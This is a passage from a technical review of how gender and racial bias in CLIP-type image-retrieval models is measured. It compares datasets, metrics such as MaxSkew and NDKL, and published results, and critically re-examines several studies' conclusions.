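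The people in FairFace's photographs did not choose their own labels. Al Sahili and colleagues call its race categories self-identified, but this is almost certainly wrong. Slyman and colleagues describe its gender and age labels as perceived, and point out that most fairness datasets record only annotators' judgements. Annotators can disagree. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* had two people label the race of people in 648 images, and their agreement was 0.654, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Disagreement was high among the White, Latino and Middle Eastern groups, and between East Asian and Southeast Asian. Those images were not from FairFace, but FairFace relies on the same distinctions, so different annotators would probably have given some of its images different race labels.

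FairFace's creators aimed for groups of similar size, so the groups may not be exactly equal. Al Sahili and colleagues state that each of the 14 combinations of race and gender has about 782 images in the validation set, but that figure is an average (10,954 divided by 14) and would be the same however unequal the groups were. Unequal groups can raise MaxSkew when the targets are equal shares. If one race made up 19% of the gallery instead of 14%, about 19% of the results in a random ranking would be from that race, and MaxSkew would be about 0.29. Slyman and colleagues avoid the problem by using each group's share of the gallery as its target.

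UTKFace has 23,708 cropped faces of people aged 1 to 105, in five racial groups: White, Black, Asian, Indian and Others. Berg and colleagues note that it differs from FairFace in how its lighting, colour quality and camera angles vary.

### PATA and the argument for scenes

Seth and colleagues built PATA (Protected Attribute Tag Association) because they thought cropped faces made a poor test. If a model ranks a cropped face high for "doctor", nothing in the picture could justify the match or rule it out. PATA's 4,934 photographs show people in 24 kinds of scene, such as an office, a laboratory, a gym and a roadside. The researchers found the photographs through image search engines and stock-photo collections and selected them by hand.

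The dataset contains 2,529 images labelled female and 2,405 labelled male. Its five racial groups range from 834 images of Indian people to 1,033 each of Caucasian and East Asian people. Seth and colleagues write that each scene has between 100 and 400 images, but the counts they list for the scenes range from 21 to 67 and add up to 834. This is also the number of images labelled Indian, so the list may cover only that group.

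Each scene has its own captions, some flattering and some not. For race, the laboratory scene has "Photo of a genius" and "Photo of a bio-terrorist", and the running scene has "Photo of a sprinter" and "Photo of a fugitive from law". Someone running down a street could be either, so a model that matches the fugitive caption mainly to one racial group is interpreting similar behaviour differently depending on race, a kind of bias that cropped faces cannot reveal.

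The table shows Seth and colleagues' average MaxSkew@k for CLIP, with k at 1,000 on FairFace and 100 on PATA.

| Captions | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Negative | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

Negative captions produced the higher skew in all four comparisons, and in three of four for a second model, FLAVA. Scores on PATA are lower, but its captions, cutoffs and number of racial groups also differ, so this does not show that scenes reduce bias. The exact values are also uncertain, because Seth and colleagues report in an appendix that they used inconsistent settings for different models, and that correcting this changes the baseline scores for CLIP and FLAVA.

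Hamidieh and colleagues make the opposite argument about cropped faces. They write that because the picture contains only a face, only the model's own bias can explain why the model matches it to a word such as "terrorist". Scenes do add other possible explanations for a match. If the women photographed as doctors are less likely to wear a stethoscope than the men, a search for "doctor" may favour men for that reason. But faces also differ in ways other than race and gender, and an experiment with generated faces, described below, shows that some of these differences have large effects.

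### The standard test and its first results

Berg and colleagues' 2022 test set the pattern for later work. Its gallery is the FairFace validation set. The queries put 33 adjectives, such as "honest" or "lazy", into eight sentence patterns, such as "This is the face of a {} person". For each query, the researcher calculates MaxSkew on the top 1,000 faces, about 9% of the gallery. The published score is the average over all queries. If the groups were equal in size, a random order would score about 0.02 for gender and 0.10 for race.

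Berg and colleagues measured gender bias in nine models. In encoder names such as ViT-B/16, "B" stands for base and "L" for large, and the number is the width in pixels of the square patches the encoder divides an image into. "Self-supervised" means the model also learned from an extra task that uses images without text.

| Training pairs | Image encoder | MaxSkew@1000 | NDKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million (CLIP) | ResNet-50 | 0.197 | 0.075 |
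| 400 million (CLIP) | ViT-B/32 | 0.185 | 0.073 |
| 400 million (CLIP) | ViT-B/16 | 0.233 | 0.103 |
| 400 million (CLIP) | ViT-L/14 | 0.202 | 0.083 |
| 15 million | ViT-B/16 | 0.259 | 0.115 |
| 15 million | ViT-B/16, self-supervised | 0.231 | 0.117 |
| 15 million | ViT-L/14 | 0.255 | 0.112 |
| 15 million | ViT-L/14, self-supervised | 0.206 | 0.066 |
| 5.6 million (images and video) | FiT-B/16 | 0.292 | 0.174 |

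With equal targets, these scores mean the favoured gender made up 60% to 67% of the top 1,000. Every model is far above the random score. The table shows where the research began, but the models date from around 2021, so it is not a guide to current systems.

Berg and colleagues conclude that models trained on more data are less biased. The bias scores fit that conclusion, averaging 0.204 for the four CLIP models and 0.238 for the four trained on 15 million pairs, while the one model trained on 5.6 million scored 0.292. But there are only three training datasets, each from a different source, so the effect of their size cannot be separated from the effect of their content. The differences are also small. A self-supervised ViT-B/16 trained on 15 million pairs scored 0.231, practically the same as CLIP's 0.233, although CLIP was trained on more than 25 times as much data.

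The evidence that self-supervised training reduces bias is a little better, because the comparison keeps the data and the encoder fixed. It lowered MaxSkew for both encoder sizes but lowered NDKL only for the larger one, and the comparison covers only two pairs of models. Encoder size alone had no consistent effect. Among CLIP's own encoders, the mid-sized ViT-B/16 was the most skewed.

### Is CLIP more biased on race than on gender?

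Berg and colleagues also measured racial bias in CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder. They found that both metrics were more than twice as high for race as for gender. MaxSkew was 0.549 for race and 0.233 for gender, and NDKL was 0.209 for race and 0.103 for gender.

As a share of its maximum, MaxSkew is lower for race (28%) than for gender (34%). If Berg and colleagues calculated NDKL over the top 1,000, as seems likely, it is also lower for race (11% of its maximum) than for gender (15%).

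Another way to measure the bias is to count how many of the 1,000 faces someone would have to replace to give every group an equal share. For a query with the average gender score, that number is about 131. For a query with the average race score, it is at least 104, because the most favoured race has about 247 places instead of 143. It could be as high as about 420, because MaxSkew depends only on the most favoured race, and three other races could be over-represented by the same amount. We therefore can't tell from the published race score whether the rankings are further from equal shares by race or by gender.

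### Real and generated faces

Hausladen and colleagues ran the ranking metrics on FairFace, UTKFace and a dataset of GAN-generated faces that they call CausalFace. Its creators started from 100 random faces and generated six versions of each, one for every combination of gender (man or woman) and apparent race (Asian, Black or White), keeping other features as similar as possible. They then varied each version's age, smile, lighting and head position, which produced 18,000 images, with 3,000 in each of the six groups. From FairFace and UTKFace, Hausladen and colleagues kept only people aged 20 or over with Asian, Black or White labels. They used CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder and set k to 1,000.

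| Score | CausalFace | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender MaxSkew | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Race MaxSkew | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Gender NDKL | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Race NDKL | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Women's skew | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Men's skew | -0.16 | -0.13 | -0.35 |
| Asian skew | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| White skew | -0.63 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Black skew | -0.98 | -1.44 | -0.53 |

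Unlike MaxSkew, the group scores show the direction of the bias. On average, the texts favoured women over men and Asian people over Black people in all three datasets. On FairFace, Black people had a skew of -1.44, which means they had less than a quarter of their target share.

CausalFace gives the clearest evidence on race because its groups are exactly equal in size. With three groups, MaxSkew cannot exceed 1.099, so the race score of 0.69 is 63% of its maximum, compared with 19% for gender. Race is therefore further from equal shares than gender, both in raw score and as a percentage of the maximum. The FairFace result is harder to interpret because Hausladen and colleagues merged the dataset's East Asian and Southeast Asian groups, so Asian people probably make up about half of their gallery. If the target was a third for each race, this alone would give Asian people a skew of about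 0.41.

CLIP's similarities also differ between groups for texts with no adjective, so a search for nearly any kind of person would tend to return the same faces. These rankings therefore do not show that CLIP associates competence or friendliness more with Asian people.

Hausladen and colleagues' gender results also conflict with Berg and colleagues' on the two photographic datasets. For ViT-B/16, Berg and colleagues found much more gender skew on FairFace (0.233) than on UTKFace (0.034, close to what chance would give), whereas Hausladen and colleagues found less on FairFace (0.12) than on UTKFace (0.26). The studies used different encoders, age ranges and texts, so both results can be correct, but neither dataset reliably reveals more bias than the other.

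CausalFace was designed for experiments that change only one feature of a face at a time. Hausladen and colleagues measured how much each change shifted a face's similarity to words for social traits, after subtracting its similarity to a neutral text. Changing the smile had more effect than changing the age, and changing the lighting had about as much effect as changing the age. Swapping one face for another of the same race and gender had the largest effect.

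The effect of smiling also differed between demographic groups. Frowning Black women scored lowest of any group on seven of the eight trait dimensions, including competence. But Black women with the broadest smiles scored highest on competence, so a single average for Black women would hide both extremes.

FairFace and UTKFace have no labels for facial expression. If the women in a gallery smile more than the men, a search for "a friendly person" may return more women because of their smiles. The person searching sees results skewed toward women either way, but Hamidieh and colleagues go too far when they say that only the model's bias can explain an association with a cropped face.

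### Stereotyped words

The adjectives in the standard test mostly describe character. Hamidieh and colleagues instead looked for words likely to reveal stereotypes. Their list, So-B-IT (Social Bias Implications Taxonomy), has 374 words about subjects such as crime, health, religion, politics and occupations. They took many of the words from earlier studies and asked the language model GPT-3.5 for more, keeping about 40% of its suggestions. They then ranked the FairFace training set for each word and examined the top 100 images, roughly 0.1% of the set.

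They scored the results by normalised entropy, not MaxSkew. Normalised entropy is 1 if every group has an equal share and 0 if one group has all the places, so higher scores are better. With equal targets, it equals 1 minus the ratio of the KL-divergence at that cutoff to its maximum. It therefore contains the same information as one step of NDKL and is equally insensitive to small imbalances. For example, a split of 63% to 37% scores 0.95.

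Hamidieh and colleagues tested four models: OpenAI's CLIP, OpenCLIP, a version trained on images of faces, and a debiased version. Gender imbalance was by far the greatest for occupations. Racial imbalance was greatest for words about religion, politics and education. Of the four models, OpenCLIP had the least racial imbalance but the most gender imbalance, so ranking the models by bias would give different results for race and gender.

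Some individual results are extreme. For "a photo of a homemaker", more than half of OpenCLIP's top 100 images were of Indian women. An equal share for each of the 14 combinations of race and gender would be about seven images, so the skew for this group is about 1.95, which chance cannot explain. A search for "terrorist" returned mostly Middle Eastern men.

The category averages call for more caution because some words on the list are not neutral queries. In the occupation category, the word most strongly associated with men was "delivery man", and the word most strongly associated with women was "princess". A model that returns men for "delivery man" is following the text. Such words inflate the measured gender imbalance for occupations, though "homemaker" and "CEO" would still be a problem without them. Hamidieh and colleagues also chose words because they suspected a stereotype, which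 is a good way to find the worst failures but means the averages don't measure how skewed an ordinary search would be.

### Tracing bias to the training data

OpenAI has not released the images and captions it used to train CLIP, so researchers who want to trace a bias to its source use OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web.

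Hamidieh and colleagues searched the captions in LAION-400M for occupations that appeared with a gendered pronoun. The pronoun was female in 69% of the captions with "nurse" and male in 74% of those with "CEO". Captions leave out much of what is in a picture, so *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* labelled the images as well. It used detection software to find nearly 200 million people large enough to label, and trained classifiers to assign a perceived gender and race to each. Men made up about 42% of the people and women 35%. White people made up about 28%, four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. For more than half of the people, the race classifier could not assign a group.

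The study then looked at images whose captions contained one of 63 words about crime. Relative to their share of the whole dataset, men appeared 57% more often in these images, Black people 51% more often, and Middle Eastern people 206% more often, or about three times as often. White people appeared 22% less often. These correlations could lead a model trained on the images and captions to place "terrorist" near Middle Eastern faces, as OpenCLIP does.

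To test the link for gender, the researchers took 2,261 words for social categories, such as "sailor" and "client". For each word, they calculated the share of women in the images whose captions contained it, then measured how much closer an OpenCLIP model placed the word to photographs of women than to photographs of men. The correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 depending on the test photographs, and was highest when they came from LAION-400M itself.

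The paper summarises this by saying that the data predict 60–70% of gender bias. This figure is the share of the variation between words that a straight-line fit explains, so it concerns why the model links "nurse" with women more strongly than "sailor". If the model associated every word more strongly with men by the same amount, the figure would not change, although searches would return more men. The percentage also does not apply to MaxSkew, because the study compares average similarities, not rankings. For race, the results were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with images of people who were not White.

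Slyman and colleagues changed the training data. They studied SemDeDup, a method that reduces the compute needed for training by removing images with nearly the same content as others. It groups similar images by their CLIP embeddings and keeps one from each set of near-duplicates. The researchers trained one ViT-B/16 model on all of LAION-400M that they could still download, another on the half that SemDeDup kept, and a third on a half chosen by their own variant, FairDeDup. From each set of near-duplicates, FairDeDup keeps the image that best matches whichever of 110 demographic descriptions is least represented so far.

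They tested all three on the FairFace validation set with 240 captions like those of Berg and colleagues and k at 1,000.

| Training data | Gender MaxSkew | Gender MinSkew | Race MaxSkew | Race MinSkew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of LAION-400M | 0.123 | -0.159 | 0.432 | -0.545 |
| Half, chosen by SemDeDup | 0.153 | -0.223 | 0.401 | -0.583 |
| Half, chosen by FairDeDup | 0.125 | -0.182 | 0.372 | -0.513 |

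SemDeDup raised gender MaxSkew by 24%. If the gallery has equal numbers of men and women, that means the favoured gender's share rose only slightly, from about 56.5% to 58.3%. For race, the two metrics moved in opposite directions: the most favoured group lost some of its advantage, while the least favoured group fell further behind. FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup on gender and race but worse on age, with a MaxSkew of 0.296 compared with 0.224.

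Accuracy on ImageNet, counting an answer as correct if it was among the model's five best guesses, barely changed, falling from 89.9% to 89.7% for both pruned datasets. The usual benchmark would therefore not have revealed a change in skew. But Slyman and colleagues report only one model for each version of the data. Random choices during training can make models differ even when their data is identical, and the experiment does not show how much of a difference of 0.03 this could explain.

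### Model size, data size and data source

The model trained on all of LAION-400M scored 0.123 for gender and 0.432 for race, lower than the 0.233 and 0.549 that Berg and colleagues found for OpenAI's CLIP with the same type of encoder. The captions and possibly the targets differed, so this is only a hint that the source of the data matters. Al Sahili and colleagues examined this directly by comparing CLIP with OpenCLIP. They also compared a small encoder (ViT-B/32) with a large one (ViT-L/14), and 400 million LAION pairs with 2 billion.

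Their "Max Skew" is the relative gap between two groups' rates of receiving a label, so the scores below cannot be set beside MaxSkew@k. They measured it for labels about crime, about "communion" (whether someone seems friendly and trustworthy) and about "agency" (whether someone seems powerful and wealthy). These are the results for crime on FairFace:

| Model | Training pairs | Gender gap | Average racial gap | Faces given a crime label |
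|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 400 million | 1.19 | 1.81 | 8% |
| CLIP, large | 400 million | 0.23 | 5.28 | 13% |
| OpenCLIP, small | 400 million | 0.45 | 1.64 | 6% |
| OpenCLIP, large | 400 million | 2.18 | 2.76 | 3% |
| OpenCLIP, small | 2 billion | 1.07 | 1.30 | 5% |
| OpenCLIP, large | 2 billion | 2.65 | 4.02 | 3% |

According to the abstract, replacing CLIP's data with LAION makes a model fairer on gender and more skewed on race, but this is probably backwards. In the table, the large encoder's gender gap rises from 0.23 to 2.18, and its racial gap falls from 5.28 to 2.76. Averaging the three kinds of label gives four comparisons between CLIP's data and LAION, one for each encoder size on FairFace and on PATA. The gender gap rises in three of them, and the racial gap falls in three. The paper's section on data sources also contradicts the abstract by describing OpenCLIP as the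 more gender-biased model.

The same averages support the claim about model size better. The larger OpenCLIP encoder had a larger racial gap in all four comparisons and a larger gender gap in three. The larger CLIP encoder had a smaller gender gap on both datasets. With the larger encoder, CLIP's racial gap more than doubled on FairFace and nearly halved on PATA, although the paper describes CLIP's racial skew as roughly unchanged.

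Al Sahili and colleagues also write that more LAION data made OpenCLIP more biased in every case, but in their table bias rises in five of eight averages and falls in the other three. The increases are enough to reject the idea that a larger dataset is automatically fairer, which Berg and colleagues' results had seemed to support. But the mixed results don't show that a larger dataset is usually worse.

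Much of the apparent effect of the data source on gender bias arises because the formula measures a relative gap. The large CLIP encoder gave 13% of the faces a crime label, while the large OpenCLIP encoder trained on 400 million pairs gave one to only 3%. If the faces are half men and half women, CLIP's gap of 0.23 corresponds to rates of about 14.3% for one gender and 11.7% for the other. OpenCLIP's gap of 2.18 corresponds to much lower rates for both, about 4.6% and 1.4%. OpenCLIP's relative gap is more than nine times as large as CLIP's, but the difference in percentage points rises only from 2.7 to 3.1.

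The racial gaps are even more sensitive to low rates, because a group that almost never receives the label has a very large relative gap with every other group. In the original audit of CLIP, the rates of crime-related labels were 24.9% for White people and 1.3% for East Asian people. By this formula, the gap between those two groups would be about 18. An average racial gap of 5.28 can therefore come largely from one or two groups with very low rates, and it does not show which group the model most often labels as criminal.

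## What else can raise or lower the score

A ranker that shuffles the gallery at random treats men and women alike, but its MaxSkew is still above zero because the metric counts a surplus of one gender that arose by chance as much as one the model produced. Published scores also depend on how many of the top results the researcher counts, what surrounds the people in the photographs, which images and queries are in the test, and details of the calculation that papers often leave out.

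### Chance

Suppose half the people in a large gallery are men and a ranker orders the photographs at random. Each place in the top k is then like a coin toss, so the men's share of those places averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√k), which is 5 percentage points when k is 100.

If one gender's share is 0.5 + g, its ratio to an equal target is 1 + 2g. MaxSkew is therefore ln(1 + 2g), which is close to 2g when g is small. For a bell-shaped distribution, the average distance from the centre is √(2/π) standard deviations, or about 0.8. Multiplying these together gives the random baseline for two equal groups:

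average MaxSkew@k ≈ 2 × √(2/π) × 1/(2√k) = √(2/(πk))

Because ln(1 + 2g) is always a little below 2g, the true average is slightly lower than the formula gives. With more groups the baseline is much higher, because more groups could exceed their target by chance and each target is smaller.

| k | Two groups, formula | Two groups, after the logarithm | Seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.16 | 0.14 | about 0.55 |
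| 100 | 0.08 | 0.075 | about 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.025 | about 0.1 |

Smith and colleagues ran a random ranker on COCO photographs with equal numbers of men and women. It scored 0.14 at k = 25 and 0.07 at k = 100, in line with the table. (The baseline falls slightly when the top k is a sizeable part of the gallery, as it was here.)

Averaging over many queries doesn't remove this baseline. MaxSkew is never negative, so a chance surplus of men on one query can't cancel a chance surplus of women on another. As queries are added, the average for a random ranker at k = 25 settles at 0.14.

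Subtracting the baseline from a model's score can understate its bias. A model that tends to return 60% men would score ln 1.2, or 0.18, if chance played no part. At k = 25 it scores about 0.20 on average, because chance sometimes adds to the men's surplus and sometimes reduces it. Subtracting the baseline of 0.14 leaves 0.06, a third of the true figure. At k = 1,000 the same model scores 0.18 and a random ranker 0.025, so the two are easy to tell apart. A score near the baseline at a small k is therefore weak evidence that a model is fair.

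### How far down the list to count

The usual test sets k at 1,000, which is about 9% of the FairFace validation set. On a site that shows 25 photographs at a time, that is 40 pages of results, and few people look past the first few. If a model filled the first page with men and returned equal numbers of men and women across the other 39, its MaxSkew@1000 would be 0.025, the same as a random ranker's.

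A small k is closer to what users see, but it makes the score more subject to chance. One remedy is to keep k at 25, average the score over hundreds of queries, and compare it with a random ranker's average on the same gallery. This helps less than the number of queries suggests, because similar queries tend to return the same faces. "A photo of a kind person" and "a photo of a caring person", for example, are not two independent tests. Researchers can also report scores at several values of k without ranking the images again. Berg and colleagues note that a single value isn't enough, though their main tables use only k = 1,000.

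Scores at different depths should be compared only alongside a random ranker's scores at the same depths. On the balanced COCO photographs, CLIP's MaxSkew fell from 0.24 at k = 25 to 0.19 at k = 100, but the random ranker's score fell by 0.07 over the same range. Chance alone may therefore explain CLIP's drop, which does not by itself show that men or women are concentrated at the very top of the list.

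The same k covers a different share of the images in datasets of different sizes. Seth and colleagues used k = 1,000 for FairFace, following Berg and colleagues, and chose k = 100 for PATA to retrieve roughly the same proportion of the images. But 100 is 2% of PATA's 4,934 photographs, and matching FairFace would have taken about 450. If each caption ranked only the photographs of its own scene, about 206 on average, then 100 was nearly half of them. In either case, the proportions retrieved from the two datasets differ by a factor of more than four.

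### The scene around the person

Photographs of people also show their surroundings, which can hint at gender. Smith and colleagues grouped the COCO images by their captions and found more men than average in the sports groups, and more women than average in kitchens, bathrooms, streets and parks. To test how well the surroundings alone predict gender, they blacked out every person and trained a classifier on the rest of the image. Given one picture of each gender, it ranked the two correctly 63.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that saw the whole picture was correct only 71.9% of the time, and one that read the captions, with the gendered words replaced, reached 78.0%.

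These clues are enough to produce a high MaxSkew without any preference for a gender. Smith and colleagues built a ranker that uses no pictures or gendered words. It takes each of these neutral captions as a query and ranks the others by the words they share with it, giving rare words more weight.

| Ranker | All photographs, k = 25 | All photographs, k = 100 | Equal numbers of men and women, k = 25 | Equal numbers of men and women, k = 100 |
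|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Word matching | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| CLIP | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The word matcher scores within 0.01 of CLIP in every column. A caption about skateboarding retrieves other captions about skateboarding, and most of the skateboarders are men. Equalising the numbers of men and women in the gallery barely reduces the measured bias, because the gallery still shows mostly men skateboarding and mostly women in kitchens.

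A model can therefore score 0.24 on COCO without responding to gender. CLIP may still respond to it, since two rankers can reach the same score for different reasons. CLIP's ranking might depend less on the scene than the word matcher's does, and favour one gender among the skateboarders. The result matters most when researchers use the score to decide whether the bias comes from the model or the photographs.

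#### Changing the person and keeping the scene

Smith and colleagues then tried to hold the scene fixed. They took 11,541 COCO photographs that each contain one person of known gender, cut out the person, and used InstructPix2Pix, an image-editing model, to redraw the person from instructions such as "Turn this person into a woman". They then pasted the result back into the original background. Many of the edits were poor, so they kept only those whose nearest neighbours, by CLIP embedding, included enough real photographs and enough people of the intended gender. The resulting dataset, GENSYNTH, has 3,973 scenes, each with one version showing a man and one showing a woman.

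The five models tested were CLIP, two debiased versions of it, and two OpenCLIP models. On the original photographs of these scenes, MaxSkew@25 ranged from 0.23 to 0.29. Equalising the numbers of men and women gave almost the same spread, 0.22 to 0.28. On the edited pairs, the range shrank to 0.22–0.24. At k = 100, it shrank from 0.16–0.22 to 0.17–0.19. Much of the apparent difference between models therefore came from how they respond to scenes, and a ranking based on ordinary photographs would have been misleading.

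The scores reported by Smith and colleagues don't support their further conclusion that measured gender bias is largely due to scenes and other background information rather than to gender itself. If a model responded only to the scene, the two versions of each photograph would get nearly the same similarity and sit side by side in the ranking. The top 25 would then contain 13 people of one gender and 12 of the other, and MaxSkew would be about 0.04. If random flaws in the editing separated some of the pairs, the score could rise only as far as the random baseline of 0.14. The models scored at least 0.22, so something that differs consistently between the man and woman versions must be affecting their rank.

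A difference in the score could come from gender or from the editing. Smith and colleagues warn that InstructPix2Pix may add pink clothes to make a person feminine and a beard to make them masculine. The filter may make this worse, because it keeps the edits whose CLIP embeddings fall among those of people of the intended gender. CLIP recognised the gender in 95.5% of the edits that passed, compared with 83.9% before filtering and 93.6% of the real photographs. Gender is therefore slightly more obvious in GENSYNTH than in real photographs, at least to the model under test. The filter also favours simple scenes, and only about a third of the photographs passed it.

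#### Changing the scene and keeping the person

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, avoided image generators for this reason. They left the people unchanged and edited the rest of each photo by blacking out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, blurring the background, shifting the colours or changing the brightness. They used four photo datasets with gender labels, including COCO and FACET, balanced the numbers of men and women, and measured how much MaxSkew@1000 changed for five CLIP-type models.

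Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the score by 3% to 22%, depending on the model and the dataset. A light blur of the background changed it by 4% to 43%, and a strong blur by up to 51%. In one search for "a photo of an unkind person", a light blur replaced nine of the top ten images. The order of the models from most to least biased also changed. Changing the brightness had little effect, with changes below 3% on three of the four datasets. This is a useful control because it shows that not every edit to the images changes the score much.

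Hirota and colleagues attribute the pattern to how closely each feature is linked to gender. On three datasets, a classifier given only a list of the objects in a picture predicted the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time, while one given only the lighting did little better than chance. Across models and datasets, features that predicted gender more accurately tended to shift the score more, with a correlation of 0.54.

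The link with gender can't be the whole explanation. On PHASE, one of the four collections, colours predicted gender slightly better than backgrounds did (68% against 66%). But shifting the colours changed the scores by less than 8%, while blurring the background changed them by up to 51%. Blurring or partly blacking out a photograph also makes it more unusual for the model, and the experiment doesn't match the changes on this. The published figures are absolute percentages, so they don't show whether the scene had been raising or lowering the score.

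Hirota and colleagues conclude that current tests reflect how models respond to these other features rather than gender bias. That conclusion overstates the result for CLIP-type models. A 15% change turns a score of 0.20 into 0.17 or 0.23, which is enough to reorder models with similar scores but leaves most of the imbalance. Together, the two studies are good evidence against ranking models by small differences on ordinary photographs, but weaker evidence against the finding that the results are skewed.

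### Part of the gallery, or part of the queries

If scenes matter this much, a model's bias on a whole collection may not match its bias on the photographs a particular user cares about. Ramos and colleagues tested this with 29 OpenCLIP models that differ in size, amount of training data and training time. They clustered 4,614 photographs of people from PHASE separately in each model's embedding space, then looked for images that were grouped together in all 29 models. Five such groups had at least 100 images each: watermarked photographs, sports, music, people walking, and guitars.

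In this part of their study, Ramos and colleagues used KL-divergence instead of MaxSkew. For each demographic group, they measured how often a photograph's correct caption was among the model's five highest-ranked captions. They then scaled these success rates to add up to 1 and calculated the KL-divergence between them and equal rates. A high score means that the model matches captions to one group's photographs more accurately than to another's. The score doesn't measure who appears in the results for a neutral query.

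The 29 models were ranked by bias on the whole collection and again on each cluster. If overall bias predicted bias within clusters, each cluster's ranking would match the overall one.

| Cluster | Rank correlation with overall gender bias | Rank correlation with overall skin-tone bias |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Sports | -0.01 | -0.08 |
| Music | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Walking | 0.16 | 0.23 |
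| Guitars | -0.12 | not available |

Only the correlations for watermarked photographs were statistically significant. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias of any model on the guitar photographs.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise. A cluster of about 100 photographs may include only 30 women, and a success rate based on 30 photographs has a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points either way. Rankings based on such rates would agree poorly with other rankings, even if each model's true bias were the same in every cluster. The result is a good reason not to assume that an overall score applies to a particular kind of photograph, but it doesn't establish how much bias varies. It also isn't a finding about MaxSkew, which would need larger clusters for the same comparison.

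There is direct evidence that the choice of queries can change MaxSkew. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured gender bias on the FairFace validation set using four kinds of text, with k fixed at 1,000.

| Queries | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-L/14, higher resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 29 adjectives | 0.219 | 0.199 |
| 41 occupations | 0.335 | 0.315 |
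| 33 activities | 0.198 | 0.232 |
| 25 stereotypes | 0.325 | 0.300 |

For the smaller encoder, switching from activities to occupations raises the favoured gender's average share from about 61% to 70%, with no change to the model. Which encoder looks worse also depends on the queries, since the larger one is less skewed on three of the lists but more skewed on the activities. The occupation test also uses a slightly different gallery, because An and colleagues left out faces labelled as under three or over 70 years old, which is sensible for a search for doctors.

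### When two papers disagree about the same model

OpenAI's CLIP is a fixed set of published weights, so two teams that run the same test on it should get the same score. On FairFace, the scores are close. Using the ViT-B/16 encoder and adjectives, An and colleagues got a gender score of 0.219 and list a published score of 0.229, while Berg and colleagues got 0.233 with a similar list of adjectives. But on UTKFace, the gender score that Han and colleagues reported in July 2026 is more than three times as high as the one from Berg and colleagues.

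| CLIP ViT-B/16, gender | Berg and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace, MaxSkew@1000 | 0.233 | 0.218 |
| FairFace, NDKL | 0.103 | 0.088 |
| UTKFace, MaxSkew@1000 | 0.034 | 0.114 |
| UTKFace, NDKL | 0.014 | 0.080 |

The favoured gender had just under 52% of the top 1,000 at the lower UTKFace score and 56% at the higher one. This gap is large enough to reverse a conclusion. Han and colleagues' debiasing method lowers the UTKFace score to 0.051, which is still above the score Berg and colleagues reported for the model without debiasing.

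The cutoff doesn't explain the gap between the two studies' scores, because both used k = 1,000. The target probably doesn't either, because Han and colleagues compare results with equal shares, and Berg and colleagues give equal shares as their example. If one team had used the gallery's shares instead, this could explain the whole gap in MaxSkew only if one gender made up at least 54% of UTKFace. Even then, such a small change of target would be unlikely to raise NDKL from 0.014 to 0.080. The rankings must have been different, with a greater gender imbalance near the top in the later study.

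The remaining possible causes are the queries and the photographs. Berg and colleagues list their adjectives and sentence patterns and state that they ranked all of UTKFace. Han and colleagues say they used neutral queries but don't list them, and they don't say which UTKFace images were in the gallery. They mention a training split, so they may have ranked only the remaining images. That alone is unlikely to explain their higher score, because a smaller gallery would normally lower the score at a fixed k, as the top 1,000 would include a larger share of the images. Different queries are a more likely explanation, since the choice of queries affects scores on FairFace so much. But they would have to raise the score on UTKFace while leaving it almost unchanged on FairFace, which is odd. Without the list of queries, the papers don't contain enough information to identify the cause.

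Other discrepancies arise within a single paper. Seth and colleagues write that correcting their inconsistent settings improved the scores without changing the trend, but their main tables still show the earlier figures, and they don't specify in the appendix which setting caused the problem. Their figures of 0.29 and 0.36 for CLIP's gender skew on FairFace are therefore poor baselines for a new method.

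Some scores differ only in their units. An and colleagues multiply MaxSkew by 100, so their table shows CLIP's 0.219 as 21.9. This scaling is usually easy to spot for gender, because the unscaled score can't exceed 0.693. But it's easy to miss when the score is very low. A printed 0.5 could mean that one gender makes up 82% of the results, or only 50.25% if the score was multiplied by 100.

### What a study has to report

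Most of these problems would disappear if papers described their tests fully. For someone else to compare a score with their own, a study needs to state:

- the exact model, including the encoder and the source of the weights;
- the gallery, including the dataset, which split of it, any images left out, and how many people of each group remain;
- every query in full, with its sentence pattern, and how the scores were averaged;
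- the value of k for MaxSkew and the length of the list for NDKL;
- the target share of each group, in numbers;
- the formula, including the base of the logarithm, any multiplication by 100, and what replaces a share of zero;
- the score of a random ranker on the same gallery with the same k and targets.

A table of each group's skew for each query would also let readers see whether a few queries dominate the average.

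For photographs with scenes, Hirota and colleagues also want studies to report how much the score changes when backgrounds are blurred or objects are hidden. This is a good idea as long as the score and its change are reported separately. They suggest that a model with a bias score of 0.05 that changes by 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a score of 0.03 that changes by 50%. But 0.03 plus 50% and 0.05 minus 10% are both 0.045, so the second model is no more biased than the first even in the worst case. They also propose multiplying the score by a penalty for instability, but the models' ranking would then depend on the weight given to the penalty.

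The most useful thing a study can publish is the ranked list of image identifiers for each query. Anyone with the dataset's labels could then calculate MaxSkew at any k, with any target distribution, and quickly find out why two papers report different scores.

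## What a lower score after debiasing shows

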